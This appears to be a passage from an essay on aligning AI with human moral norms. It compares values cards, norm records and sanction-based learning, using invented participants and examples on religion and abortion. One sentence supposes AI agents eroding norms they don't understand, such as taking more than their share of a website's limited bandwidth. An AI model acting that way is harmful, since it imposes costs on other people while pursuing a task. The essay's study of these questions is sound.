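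These invented entries apply each approach to three duties from earlier examples:

| Approach | Visiting a mother's grave | Obeying a religious leader | Refusing pork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | "Encourage people to keep promises to their families", if enough people vote for it | "Tell believers to follow their leaders", if enough people vote for it | More likely to win votes as "Respect religious diets" |
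| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The assistant reminds the son of his promise | The assistant helps a user follow her leader's ruling | The assistant leaves pork out of a Muslim family's meal plan |
| Leibo and colleagues | It is what a son does | It is what a member of this congregation does | It is what a Muslim does at any table |
| Hadfield | The model notices relatives criticising sons who stay away | The model notices that the leader's word settles arguments | The model notices disapproval when someone eats pork |

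Hadfield's approach is the best suited to obedience. A fixed list of rules can't include a leader's future instructions, but a system can record whom people obey and look up the latest ruling. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent designed along these lines. The agent asks whether the community and a given institution would each criticise an action, and uses the answers to learn which institution has authority.

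Her approach also suits rules about purity, since a model can learn a rule without finding a purpose for it. Loyalty is harder to capture this way. If a man sits with a dying friend whom everyone else has forgotten, nobody would have punished him for staying at home, so an observer looking for sanctions would miss his loyalty. The chatbot interview could easily record it.

### One claim as a card and a norm record

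None of these approaches combines a personal interview with a statement of the rule. Suppose that Helen, an invented participant, tells the chatbot that Christians should keep God's law on life. The chatbot could make her a values card called "Reverence for Life", with these attentional policies:

- MOMENTS when a life starts to seem like an inconvenience
- PASSAGES of scripture that speak to the decision
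- WAYS to support a mother who is frightened

It could then ask about the rule itself. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a grammar for splitting rules into parts, such as whom a rule applies to, what they must or mustn't do and what happens otherwise. *Institutional AI* (2026) adapts this grammar to govern AI agents, and notes that human institutions also depend on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation. A record for Helen's rule should therefore include her reason for keeping it:

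| Part of the norm record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Do not deliberately end a human life, before or after birth |
| Whom it binds | All Christians, according to Helen |
| Source | God's law, as Helen understands the Bible |
| Who endorses it | Helen. Of 100 other Christians, 45 think it binds all Christians, 20 keep it but wouldn't hold others to it, and 35 reject it |
| What follows from a breach | A sin that calls for repentance. Helen's church would offer confession and support, but some families would throw a daughter out |
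| Why Helen keeps it | God commands it, and she would keep it even if nobody could find out |
| Exceptions | Helen is unsure about cases where the mother's life is in danger |

The record restores much of what the card leaves out. It contains a prohibition, applies to people other than Helen, and has a command as its source. The participant with the Religious Adherence card could have used a record like this to limit her advice to Christians, which the chatbot never let her do. To show that the rule replaces a person's own weighing of concerns, the record would need another line, such as "Helen doesn't think Christians may balance this against other concerns".

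The record needs separate entries for "whom it binds" and "who endorses it". Without the second entry, it would turn one woman's belief about Christians into a rule that Christians have. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's notation could express the prohibition and limit it to Christians, but a rule in that notation doesn't include who supports it. Someone would also have to define "human life" before a computer could check for violations, and much of the disagreement is about that definition.

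Suppose the Christian girl asks ChatGPT what to do. With only the card, ChatGPT might ask what her faith leads her to notice about the decision. With the record as well, it could tell her that many Christians think God forbids abortion and many others don't, and ask what she believes. If she accepts the rule, ChatGPT could help her keep it.

Helen might still be dissatisfied, even though the record describes her obligation accurately. She thinks the rule binds the girl whether or not the girl accepts it, but ChatGPT would apply it only if the girl does.

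### Which norms would win?

Recording norms doesn't settle which of them a model should follow, and the standards in *Full-Stack Alignment* could favour some norms over others. By one standard, a norm is better if it lets a group reach better equilibria more reliably, where an equilibrium is a stable pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to leave on their own. Nadia's duty to repay Owen does well by this standard because people lend more readily when they expect repayment. Loyalty to friends does well for a similar reason, and obeying a leader can do well if it settles disputes quickly. The rule against pork is harder to defend on this basis, unless keeping it helps believers recognise and trust one another.

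The paper also mentions philosophers who think people should be able to justify norms to one another, for instance with reasons that nobody could reasonably reject. Nadia can meet that standard, but "God commands it" can't in a society where many people don't believe in God.

Miriam makes a good point that her rule binds only Jews, so nobody else needs to accept her reason. But many Jews don't keep the Sabbath, and they could reasonably reject that reason too. If a rule has to be justifiable to everyone it binds, it may bind only those who already accept it. Fairness would then still bind people who disagree with it, while religious duties would become voluntary, much as they do on a values card.

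### Conflict, dissent and pressure

Moral graph elicitation left norms out partly to avoid a contest over which group gets its way, and recording norms would bring some of that contest back. Rules that bind different people can coexist, as a Jewish rule about Saturdays and a Christian rule about Sundays do. But "Nobody may end a pregnancy" and "Nobody may stop a woman from ending her pregnancy" conflict because both apply to everyone. If groups knew that a chatbot would act on recorded norms, they would have reason to word their rules broadly and recruit supporters. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that political lobbying can distort systems that accept any text, and a system that accepts any rule would have the same weakness.

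A second problem is that Helen's rule also applies to the 35 Christians who reject it, and the girl may be one of them. Her parents may have had her baptised as a baby, and she may never have decided what she believes. If ChatGPT applied the rule to her because she mentioned being a Christian, it would be taking sides in a dispute among Christians. The endorsement figures show that dispute, but they depend on whom researchers ask. A survey of current church members would miss people who left because of the rule.

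Someone recording norms could also mistake pressure for consent. If every household on a street keeps the Sabbath only because it thinks the others would disapprove of a lapse, an observer would see perfect compliance and record a strong norm that nobody wants. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, cite research suggesting that group enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule, so enforcement doesn't show that a community's members support a rule. Looking for punishment, as Hadfield recommends, would make the most heavily enforced rules the easiest to find. Hadfield acknowledges that some communities have terrible values, but regards that as a human problem that AI researchers shouldn't settle by choosing the right values themselves.

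A private interview helps here because Ruth might admit to a chatbot that she would drive to the shops if the neighbours were away. Asking whether Helen would keep the rule if nobody could find out serves the same purpose. The test is imperfect, since someone who fears her family may not trust the chatbot to keep a secret.

Current models also have trouble telling a rule from a habit. Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues had a newcomer model answer difficult questions alongside two other models, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". The newcomer couldn't learn the rules from earlier rounds alone. Adding a component for working out norms helped, but the results varied widely with the rule and the model. When the other models also had meaningless habits, the newcomer copied those along with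 the rule, even when the researchers penalised it. A model like this observing a congregation could treat where people sit as seriously as what they believe about abortion.

### Leaving norms out, or keeping them separate

These drawbacks are a good reason to keep norms out of the moral graph. Republicans and Democrats in the 500-person study often agreed on which value was wiser, but they would probably agree less often about rules for each other. Users can also supply their own norms. If the girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to follow her church's teaching, she has supplied the rule and chosen to apply it. Her parents and her church can already tell her what they expect, and a chatbot that did the same would add to the pressure on her.

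But a chatbot can affect norms even if the records leave them out. Full Stack Alignment Task Force's *Full Stack Alignment a Research Plan* warns that AI agents could break down norms they don't understand, for example by using more than their share of a website's limited bandwidth. Ordinary advice could also weaken norms. If chatbots describe visiting a grave as one of several meaningful ways to spend a Sunday, some sons may stop seeing it as a duty.

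Developers could get much of the benefit by storing norm records separately from the moral graph. Participants wouldn't vote on which norm was wiser, and a model would use the records as context about a person's situation, not as rules that person must follow. This would still disappoint people who want a chatbot to hold others to their duties, but it would record Helen's belief accurately without requiring the girl to share it.

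The records could even help people who reject a norm. If the girl has already decided to have an abortion, ChatGPT can't advise her well without knowing what her family might do. ChatGPT could learn from the record that some families throw their daughters out, and ask whether she has somewhere safe to stay before she tells her parents.
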